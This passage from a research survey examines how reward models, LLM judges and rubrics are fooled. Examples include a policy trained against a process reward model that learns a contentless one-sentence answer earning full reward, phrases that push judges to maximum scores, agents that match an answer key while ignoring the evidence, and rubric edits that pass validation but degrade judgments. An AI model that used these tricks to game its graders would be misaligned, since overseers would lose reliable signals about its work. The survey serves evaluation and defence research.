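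Scores on both benchmarks fell steeply as more statements were reversed, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If both the score and the share of altered sentences run from 0 to 1, reversing a tenth of the sentences lowers the score by about 0.04 on HealthBench and 0.06 on WildBench. This is compatible with the many ties that Farrow and colleagues found, since a single wrong sentence may not violate any criterion in the rubric, even though reversing many sentences probably will.

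Irrelevant text had much less effect. The researchers often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. Rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain, and a padded answer still contains it. Padding is also much easier for a policy to produce than a well-placed falsehood, so a grader that doesn't penalize it lets the policy write long, unfocused answers.

### Polished answers with a hidden flaw

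Ordinary reward models don't use a rubric, so a bad rubric can't explain their errors. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one answer is sound and the other has a flaw that good presentation might hide. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single flaw. Three law students then reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The flawed answers were only 1% longer on average, so a preference for length can't explain much of the result. The other pairs use general questions from RewardBench.

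The pairs fall into 13 categories. Some flawed answers cite fake authorities or leave out a necessary step in the argument. Others flatter the user, drop caveats that a careful lawyer would keep, or answer a slightly different question. The table shows the share of test pairs in which each reward model scored the sound answer higher. Its last two columns cover the categories the researchers later tried to repair.

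| Reward model | Size | All categories | Worst category | Target categories before repair | Target categories after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | 53.2% | 85.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | 58.9% | 78.9% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | 75.1% | 92.4% |
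| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | 67.9% | 90.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | 65.9% | 84.4% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | 57.5% | 87.0% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | 73.2% | 88.4% |

Of the 104 combinations of model and category, ten were below 50%. The categories have only 46 to 134 test pairs, so a model that is guessing could easily score 44% or 46%. Only two results are clearly worse than guessing. GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the answer without its caveats almost four times in five, and the smallest Skywork model preferred the flawed answer about two times in three in one of the fake-authority categories. Guessing is still a problem in a reward model, because a policy then gets no consistent signal to keep its caveats.

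The results differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. In one category of broken reasoning, six of the eight models preferred the sound answer every time. In the other, the eight models preferred it in 46% to 79% of pairs. A developer who tested only the easier category would conclude that the reward models understand legal reasoning.

The repair changes the last step of scoring. These reward models turn a response into a long list of numbers, h, and compute the score as a weighted sum, w · h. Liu and colleagues took pairs in which a model had scored the flawed answer higher and averaged the difference between the two lists to get a direction that approximates the model's internal representation of the flaw. They then reduced or reversed the part of w that pointed in that direction, without retraining the model. They did this for the three or four professional categories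 in which each model did worst.

In these target categories, the average share of correct preferences rose from 62% to 86%, while fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs reached about 70% at best. These averages come from the paper's full results, but in the text the researchers report a somewhat smaller gain of 21.1 points. They also write that all eight models improved in the other categories, although three got slightly worse, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The method repairs known flaws effectively and takes few resources. The researchers didn't train a policy against the edited reward models, so they don't know whether the policy would learn to exploit a different flaw.

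### Process reward models

For mathematics, developers often want a grader that checks the reasoning as well as the final answer. A *process reward model* reads a problem and a solution, and scores each step of the solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM in sizes of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used edited solutions first, then optimised text, then full training runs, so their results show how well each kind of test predicts the next.

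The models turn step scores into a reward in different ways. Skywork's models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward is the last step's score. Qwen's model looks for the first mistake, and the reward is the lowest score of any step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the reward is 0.8 under Skywork's rule and 0.2 under Qwen's.

The researchers used GPT-4o to edit solutions or their attached problems, and checked the edits with GPT-4o and some manual review. The table gives the average change in reward for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

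| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the problem changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Problem replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Problem removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models passed the invariance test, as rewording changed the great majority of rewards by less than 0.1. They were much less consistent at detecting substantive changes. Qwen's model usually detected changed numbers, but its rewards barely changed when the problem was missing altogether. Skywork's model gave only slightly lower rewards to solutions with a false assumption. Some of those small reductions are reasonable, since in the paper's example the added assumption (that two numbers are greater than 20) is followed by the original calculation.

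The paper's text and table give conflicting results for solutions paired with unrelated problems. According to the text, Skywork's model reliably penalised the mismatch, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while Qwen's model mostly missed it. In the table, however, the average drop is larger for Qwen's model. It is therefore unclear which model handles mismatches better, but in both accounts many mismatched solutions still receive a high reward.

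### Optimised text and the training runs

Next, the researchers looked for text that would raise the reward of a bad solution. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and used the reward model's internals to optimise a passage of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They then added the same passage to eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The table gives the average rewards without the passage and with a 100-token passage.

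| Process reward model | AIME 2024, without | AIME 2024, with | AIME 2025, without | AIME 2025, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Optimised text pushed rewards above 0.9 only with the smallest model. It barely affected the larger Skywork model and lowered the rewards from Qwen's. These results give little evidence of a general weakness to optimised text, although the paper's introduction cites the rewards above 0.9 and describes "consistent vulnerabilities".

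The failed search is also only weak evidence that the other two models are safe. The best 100-token passage for Skywork 7B did slightly worse than the best 50-token passage, and the passage for Qwen did worse than adding nothing, which suggests that the search was missing better options.

Tiwari and colleagues confirmed this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With Skywork 1.5B as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. With Qwen 7B, which had resisted the optimised text, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The paper's headline figures, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combine the two runs.

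The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the rewards. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3–4% is about one problem, and a model this small would have done poorly with any reward. The researchers did not run a comparison in which the policy was rewarded for correct answers, so we can't attribute all of the low accuracy to the process reward models. Still, both rewards clearly rose to high levels without any matching improvement in the answers.

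The policies got there in different ways. The one trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of its gain came from style, the researchers had it solve AIME 2025 problems and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after the rewording. They attribute the part that disappeared to style:

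(0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 ÷ 0.395 ≈ 43%

This figure applies to a single run with the 1.5B Skywork model, although the abstract presents it more generally. The researchers also didn't reword the solutions from before training, so some of the drop may come from rewording itself. Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so the remaining 57%, which they call the content component, doesn't reflect better mathematics. It may be the reward for wrong reasoning that looks convincing in any wording.

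Still, rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's reward by only 0.02 on average. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size, but the most likely explanation is that the policy learned phrasings that the reward model overvalues and that ordinary solutions rarely contain. A reward model that passes an invariance test on ordinary text may therefore fail the same test on text that a policy learns to write.

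### Answers with no content

The policy trained with Qwen's model stopped doing mathematics and learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward is the lowest score of any step, and this single step earned full marks because a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no mistake.

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024), Raina, Liusie and Gales found short phrases that raised the score of almost any text they were added to. They developed the phrases on a small open model, but the phrases also made Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and ChatGPT give maximum scores regardless of the text. The attack worked much better on judges that scored a single text than on judges that compared two. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) cites another 2024 attack, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, in which "null models" that gave the same answer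 to every question had high win rates.

These results come from older judges and are a poor guide to how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would respond to the same tricks. The Qwen run is the closest recent case to the constant answer. It used a specialised reward model rather than a general judge, but it is more worrying in one respect, because the policy learned to give the empty answer through ordinary training, without anyone designing it.

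### Correct answers that ignore the evidence

More recent judges have faced subtler damage, where the answer still matches the answer key but the evidence for it is gone. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied AI agents that answered 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets recording how active each gene is in individual cells. A high score is supposed to show that the agent worked out the answers from the data.

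One question asks which gene marks a certain type of cell, the endothelial cell, in human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. The researchers changed the data files in three ways and left the question alone:

- In the *null* version, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the labels. The data still supported PECAM1.
- In the *withdrawal* version, they deleted PECAM1 from every file, so the data could no longer settle the question.
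- In the *flip* version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, so the data now supported PAX7.

They changed the data for the other questions in similar ways, for example by removing a group of patients or reducing the number of cells of one type. They confirmed each change by recalculating the statistic that decides the answer. The agents then started afresh on each version. After a withdrawal, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, often by ruling out the other options or relying on what they already knew. After a flip, they followed the new evidence in only 61% of runs.

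Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the agents' work. Each judge read the question, the original answer key, a shortened record of the analysis and the final answer. Neither was told that the data might have changed. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average size of the change in score between runs on the original data and runs on the edited data. The last column gives the chance that a run that followed the flipped data outscored one that didn't, with ties counted as half.

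| Grader | Null | Withdrawal | Flip | Following the flip scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Exact match with the key | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, stricter instructions | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stricter instructions | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Unlike the other tests, this one did not edit the answers directly, so the score changes depend on how the agents reacted as well as on the judges. Much of the 0.44 change in the flip column comes from agents that followed the data and lost points for disagreeing with the key, so it is weak evidence of healthy sensitivity. The last column is more informative. It shows that under the standard instructions, both judges nearly always gave the higher score to the agent that had ignored the evidence.

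This is partly a result of the design, because the flipped data no longer supported the judges' key. The withdrawals are a fairer test because the key is still biologically true and only the evidence is missing. In one such run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the gene it needed was absent and called its answer a "low-confidence extrapolation", but still chose the option in the key. The benchmark gave it full credit, and Opus 5.5 gave it 6 out of 10.

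The benchmark is meant to measure analysis, though recalling a true fact is fine if the user only wants a correct answer. A policy trained on such scores could learn to score well by remembering published findings, a habit that would be useless on new data. The agents could often do the analysis. On ten of the questions, replacing gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of Claude runs that followed flipped evidence from 58% to 93%.

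Using another company's judge did not expose the problem. Across 306 runs, the overall scores from Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rank correlation of 0.91, and the two judges agreed perfectly on which answers were correct. This agreement on correctness was almost guaranteed because both judges were given the same answer key, so it does little to show whether either judge was checking the analysis.

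Changing the instructions helped much more. Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key was not enough and that answers without support from the agent's own analysis must score low. The chance that an agent following the flipped data outscored one that ignored it rose to 0.83 with Opus 5.5 as the judge and 0.73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on the null versions became only slightly less stable. Opus 5.5 lowered its score for the run with the missing gene from 6 to 2.

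## Rewording, reordering and reversing the rubric

Zhang and Li's stricter instructions changed the judges' scores by changing what counted as good work. A judge should respond to that kind of change, but replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" should not affect its scores. To distinguish the two kinds of response, researchers keep the answer and the judge fixed and edit only the rubric or the prompt around it.

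### Equivalent and reversed rubrics

Like edits to an answer, edits to a rubric can be meaning-preserving or meaning-changing. The table gives the main types.

| Change | Example | Expected effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "must not" becomes "is prohibited from" | none |
| Order | the same criteria or score levels in a different order | none |
| Numbering | "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent" | none, once the score is converted back |
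| Strictness | "any violation" becomes "clear and significant violations" | none, or a more lenient verdict |
| Negation | "advises rest" becomes "does not advise rest" | always reverses |
| Opposite | "advises rest" becomes "advises against rest" | reverses if the answer met the original criterion, otherwise may stay the same |

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both kinds of edit on judges that read a safety policy and decide whether an AI agent broke it. A language model rewrote the policy, and three annotators confirmed that the equivalent versions kept the same exceptions, strictness and default rule. The judges were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers also reran identical prompts and subtracted the verdicts that changed without any edit.

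Equivalent rewrites of the policy flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. For three of the four judges, moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front was the most disruptive edit. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. The second result matters because equivalent rewrites would also have no effect on a judge that ignored the policy.

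The judges that Weng and colleagues tested respond to the policy's meaning, and some also react to its layout. The researchers conclude that judges react to the two kinds of change "with comparable strength", but the smallest effect of a lenient policy is more than three times the largest excess from an equivalent rewrite. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge added later, had no excess flips under equivalent rewrites.

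The paper also counts "unreasonable" flips, which an equivalent rewrite causes on a case that is clear-cut according to human labels. They made up 18% to 43% of all flips for the four smaller judges and 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are shares of flips, not of verdicts, so a judge can have a high figure even if its verdicts rarely change.

### Five wordings of one judge prompt

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied ordinary rewording on a much wider range of tasks. They had Claude 3 Opus write four variants of each established judge prompt. For example, one variant replaced "Is the response understandable?" with a question about whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B then scored the same answers with the original prompt and its four variants, in 33 combinations of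 dataset and scoring task.

The five prompts produced identical scores for only 32% of items on yes-or-no tasks and 14% on tasks with more score levels. When the researchers ran one prompt five times, 89.8% of items got the same score every time, so randomness explains little of the disagreement.

Raw agreement is hard to compare between tasks because some of it happens by chance. The paper therefore also uses kappa:

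κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge outputs yes for 90% of answers under each of two prompts, its verdicts would match 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Repeated runs of one prompt had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer follows from its source, 0.47 for whether it is correct, and 0.28 for the overall quality of open-ended responses. The paper's headline result is a fall in kappa from 0.89 to 0.24, but its breakdown by judge and task averages 0.40, which is still a large fall from 0.89.

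Some of the disagreement may come from real differences in meaning. Annotators who compared pairs of prompts rated them 76 out of 100 on average for requiring the same task. The paper's appendix acknowledges that asking whether a response is easy to comprehend may set a higher bar than asking whether it is understandable. However, ten freelancers who scored answers with the same variants had a kappa of 0.80, so the differences affected people's scores much less than the judges' scores.

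Several of these judges are old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Subasic and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed well on objective tasks and poorly on summaries, but this doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 is less affected by changes in wording.

The wording also affected which model ranked first. The researchers used the five prompts to rank four models on several tasks. On a question-answering task based on SQuAD, 43.3% of rank positions changed between prompts, and GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-Plus each ranked first under some wordings. On one dialogue task, no positions changed. The question-answering task had the least stable ranking even though it has clear right answers, which could happen if the four models were almost equally good at it. A developer who tried several reasonable prompts could publish the one that favoured its own model.

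### Predicting which scores will change

The obvious remedy is to use all five prompts and combine the scores, but this takes five times as many judge calls. Subasic and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, to predict when one prompt is enough. It uses the judge's instructions and the item to predict whether the first score will match the majority of the five. If it predicts a mismatch, the judge also scores the item with the other four prompts.

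The classifier caught 85% of the cases that needed more prompts and correctly skipped 69% of those that didn't. On judge prompts from a family it had not seen in training, it correctly skipped 66%. The researchers report that the method recovers 86% of the decisions that all five prompts would give, but 65% when the five reach no majority. They report that it uses about two judge calls per item on average, compared with five for the full method.

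The cost estimate looks too low. It assumes that the judge can stop after one call on 69% of all items, but the 69% applies only to items whose first score was already safe. On tasks with several score levels, the first score matched the majority in about 44% of cases. The share of items that stop after one call is then

0.44 × 0.694 + 0.56 × 0.149 ≈ 0.39

where 0.149 is the share of unsafe items that the classifier misses. Using the paper's figure of about 4.25 calls for the remaining items, the average is

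0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 4.25 ≈ 3.0

That saves about 40% instead of the reported 60%. The classifier is still useful, especially on yes-or-no tasks, where the first score matched the majority 94.7% of the time.

### Changing the order of the rubric

A judge that picks a score from a list of descriptions is answering a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour options in certain positions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this by rotating the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge without a position bias would then choose each of the five positions 20% of the time.

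On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. No fixed order would therefore suit every judge. When one prompt asked about several criteria, their order also affected the scores.

These shifts are large enough to matter in best-of-n selection. Reordering the score descriptions changed the top response for 15% to 41% of prompts.

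### Renumbering the scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the descriptions of the score levels but reversed their numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. A judge that follows the descriptions gives an excellent answer a 1, which converts to 5. A judge that associates high numbers with good answers may still give it a 5, which converts to 1.

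The researchers also ran the standard rubric twice, and measured how far agreement fell below that baseline:

deficit = agreement between two standard runs − agreement between standard and reversed runs

The table gives the deficit in percentage points for seven judges on five benchmarks. The MT-Bench figures are not comparable with the rest because MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale and the other benchmarks use a five-point scale.

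| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

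None of the 35 deficits is negative, but a deficit at or just above zero is weak evidence of bias. Thirty exceed 2 points (0.02), which Kim and colleagues use as a practical guide to whether an effect matters, not as a statistical test. For 25 of those 30, the confidence interval also lies entirely above zero. The effect is common, but its size varies a lot, and for GPT-5.4 it is small on four of the five benchmarks.

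Comparing the reversal with the repeated run changes which judges look reliable. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score for 97.7% of items when nothing changed but only 80.8% after the reversal, so most of its disagreement came from reversing the numbers. GPT-5.4 gave the same score for 86.2% of items when nothing changed and 81.9% after the reversal, so most of its disagreement was ordinary variation. The two judges would seem almost equally robust from the reversal results alone.

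A second check ran the reversed rubric twice. GPT-4o mini agreed with itself 90% of the time on the standard scale and 87% on the reversed one, but only 65% of the time across the two scales. The slightly lower consistency on the reversed scale explains only a small part of the drop. The prompts may also be a problem. The standard versions tell the judge to reserve the highest number for answers with almost no flaws, and a reversed prompt that kept this sentence would contradict itself. The paper says the reversed prompts change only the score direction but doesn't print them.

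### Reversing a criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge would change its verdicts when criteria were reversed to require the opposite. The researchers sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with answers by Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral-7B reversed one criterion for each conversation, and the researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

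The verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. Bagaria and colleagues argue that it should have flipped every time, so they call the remaining 83.2% and 67.8% inconsistent.

That is true only if each reversal is a strict negation. Suppose the criterion is "advises the patient to stop taking the drug" and the reversed version is "advises the patient to keep taking the drug". An answer that gives only the dose meets neither, so a judge that marks both as not met is correct.

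| Verdicts on the two criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Met one and failed the other | 168 (125 + 43) | 322 (252 + 70) |
| Failed both | 824 | 646 |
| Met both | 8 | 31 |

Almost all of the supposed inconsistency comes from answers that failed both criteria. In only 0.8% and 3.1% of cases did an answer meet both, which would be a real contradiction.

It is fairer to count only the answers that the judge first marked as meeting the criterion, since these must fail the reversed version. The paper splits the flips by direction but doesn't label which direction is which. Either reading gives a much higher success rate. For Gemma's answers, the judge flipped either 125 of 133 verdicts (94%) or 43 of 51 (84%). For Llama's, it flipped either 252 of 283 (89%) or 70 of 101 (69%).

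A judge that marks most criteria as not met, whatever the answer says, would produce a similar table, so this one doesn't prove that the judge was reliable. Settling this would require human verdicts on both versions of each criterion, or reversals that are plain negations.

In a companion experiment, Mistral-7B wrote two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen gave the expected pair of verdicts only 37.7% of the time and the exact opposite pair 17.8% of the time. Either Qwen often misjudged the answers or Mistral often failed to write them as intended. If Mistral often failed, some of its reversed criteria may be faulty too.

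The same paper trained classifiers to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the answer. They reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. The judge may be reacting to phrasing, but the result could also arise because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If a criterion asks for a detail that few answers contain, even a perfect judge will usually mark it as not met. The reversal tests were meant to rule out this second explanation but are too ambiguous to do so.

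### Locking the rubric with RULERS

If small changes in a rubric cause trouble, one solution is to fix its interpretation once and reuse it. This is the idea behind RULERS, a method that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. It has three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, usually of 20 items, with rules about what evidence each item needs. The system saves this version with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later edit, and uses it for every answer.
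2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and quotes supporting text. A program checks that the quotations really appear in the answer.
3. A statistical model adjusts the results using 200 examples that people have scored. If human scorers rarely give the top mark, for example, the adjusted scores will rarely reach it either.

The second stage adds up the marks for each quality and divides the total by the maximum. Five items marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10, or 0.6, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

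Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on two sets of student essays (ASAP 2.0 and DREsS), a set of summaries (SummHF) and a set of short texts written from structured data (WebNLG). The table shows agreement with human scores when GPT-4o mini was the judge, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. "Direct scoring" means giving the judge the original rubric and asking for one score. The third column gives the best result from any competing method after the same statistical adjustment.

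| Dataset | Direct scoring | Best adjusted alternative | RULERS | RULERS without locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| DREsS | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| SummHF | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| WebNLG | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

RULERS is clearly better on the essays. On SummHF and WebNLG, much of its advantage over direct scoring comes from the adjustment, and its lead over the best adjusted alternative is no more than about one standard error. With the two Llama judges, the checklist method CheckEval did better on SummHF even without the adjustment. Removing the locked rubric lowered agreement on all four datasets, but the drop is smaller than its standard error on both sets of essays and about 1.3 times its standard error on SummHF and WebNLG, so no single dataset gives strong evidence that locking helps.

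The researchers also compared an original rubric, a reordered one and a paraphrased one, again with GPT-4o mini. The reordered version, which they call "reversed", keeps the original meaning. Their printed example lists the score levels from lowest to highest, although the text describes reordering the criteria. They report that RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed "relatively stable" across the three versions, while methods that relied directly on the original rubric tended to vary more. The gap was smaller on WebNLG, which has a short and simple rubric. The paper shows these results in a chart without giving the numbers.

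As with reworded answers, stable overall agreement can hide changes in individual scores. In the Prompt Lottery study, the best prompt's correlation with human scores was at most 0.02 higher than the original prompt's, even though changing the prompt often changed an answer's score. The RULERS experiment would be more convincing if it included the share of individual scores that changed.

Locking may also move the problem to an earlier stage, because a language model still has to interpret the rubric once. When Hong and colleagues repeated this step three times for each dataset, the main qualities stayed the same, but the types of evidence varied. For the summaries, an average of 11.7 of the 20 checklist items required a short quotation, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Two teams that locked the same rubric could therefore get quite different checklists.

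### Why steadier scores need not be more accurate

The error in a judge's scores has two parts. If several equivalent wordings give an answer different scores, then

average squared error = (average score − intended score)² + variance across wordings

Suppose an answer deserves a 2 and five wordings give it 3, 4, 5, 4 and 4. The average score is 4, which is 2 too high, so the first part of the error is 2 squared, or 4. The variance is 0.4, for a total of 4.4. Averaging all five scores removes the variance but leaves the much larger error of 4. Choosing one wording at random and keeping it makes the score the same every time, but the expected squared error is still 4.4 because the developer might choose a wording that gives a 3 or a 5.

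Averaging over different orders of the score levels removes the position bias by design, but Xu and colleagues found that it improved agreement with human scores mainly for judges that started with a strong bias. About two-thirds of the benefit came from the first three orders.

Kim and colleagues averaged scores from the standard and reversed scales. This improved agreement with human ratings over a single standard run in 13 of 14 cases on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench. But averaging any two runs can reduce random error, so they also compared it with averaging two runs on the same scale. In 20 combinations of open-weight judge and benchmark, mixing the scales never clearly beat both two standard runs and two reversed runs. With Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, mixing was 2.8 points more accurate than two standard runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs. For that judge, the reversed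 scale seems to have worked better, and adding the standard one seems to have helped little.

Subasic and colleagues got better results by combining wordings. On three datasets with human scores, the best single prompt correlated with the human scores at 0.44 to 0.49, while the average of five prompts correlated at 0.54 to 0.55. A majority rule did better, at 0.55 to 0.63, but it requires more than half of the prompts to agree and leaves out the items where they don't. Some of its advantage may come from dropping the hardest items. The study also didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording at a higher temperature, so some of the gain from combining wordings may come from repetition alone.

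None of these repairs can add a criterion missing from the rubric. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a locked rubric keeps the original's flaws.

Training with a locked rubric would reward the same omission every time. Hong and colleagues also warn that a standardised grader may be easier to game once people learn its scoring patterns. Rotating between equivalent wordings might make some errors harder to exploit, though it would not help with an omission that all the wordings share.

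## Rubrics that pass validation and still reward the wrong answers

Before relying on a rubric, developers usually test it on a benchmark of answers that people have labelled. A judge applies the rubric to these answers, and the developers accept the rubric if the judge agrees with the labels often enough. They then use the rubric on other data, where nobody checks most of the verdicts.

### What a benchmark check leaves open

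*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) includes a typical check of a judge against human labels. GPT-5 nano judged how helpful answers were, and three people labelled 60 items from each of two question sets, AskEngineers and AskCulinary. The judge agreed with people 62% to 78% of the time on AskEngineers and 62% to 80% on AskCulinary, roughly as often as the people agreed with each other. Checking the sets separately made sense because a judge can be reliable on one subject and poor on another. But with only 60 items per set, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

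Researchers check rubrics written by language models in much the same way. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), for example, measures how often its rubrics rank the better response first on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and a set of hard chat questions.

A larger benchmark reduces the margin of error but doesn't show how well the rubric will work on other data. As with reworded answers, accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. If a judge gets 73 of 100 pairs right under each of two rubrics but makes its 27 mistakes on different pairs, its verdicts differ on 54 of the 100. Perhaps one rubric favours short answers and the other favours thorough ones. They could do equally well on a benchmark that mixes simple and complicated questions, but the rubric that favours short answers would do much worse on data where most people want an explanation.

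### Rubric-induced preference drift

In February 2026, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, gave this problem a name, *rubric-induced preference drift*, and a definition. Developers check a rubric on a benchmark and then use it on a *target*, a different kind of data that they can't fully check. Let A be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response that the dataset's labels prefer. Replacing the original rubric R with an edited rubric R′ causes drift if

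A(R′, benchmark) ≥ A(R, benchmark) − ε

A(R′, target) < A(R, target) − τ

Here ε is the small loss developers would tolerate on the benchmark, and τ is the smallest loss on the target that counts as drift. An edited rubric passes the usual check if it causes a loss of at most ε on the benchmark. If it also causes a loss of at least τ on the target, it has made the judge worse at its intended job.

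The researchers built four benchmark-target pairs from public datasets. Two concern helpfulness and use UltraFeedback as the benchmark. Their targets are real-world questions and creative-writing requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. The other two concern safety and use PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB and Anthropic's hh-rlhf. The researchers describe all of these as human-preference data, although an AI model produced UltraFeedback's labels. The judges were Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are only a rough guide to how stronger judges would behave.

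The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy on each target, where guessing would give 50%.

| Benchmark → target | Original rubric | Randomly generated | Tuned on the benchmark | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback → real-world questions | 61.9% | 57.2% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| UltraFeedback → creative writing | 59.1% | 56.2% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RMB | 82.6% | 80.2% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
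| hh-rlhf → PKU-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 67.7% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

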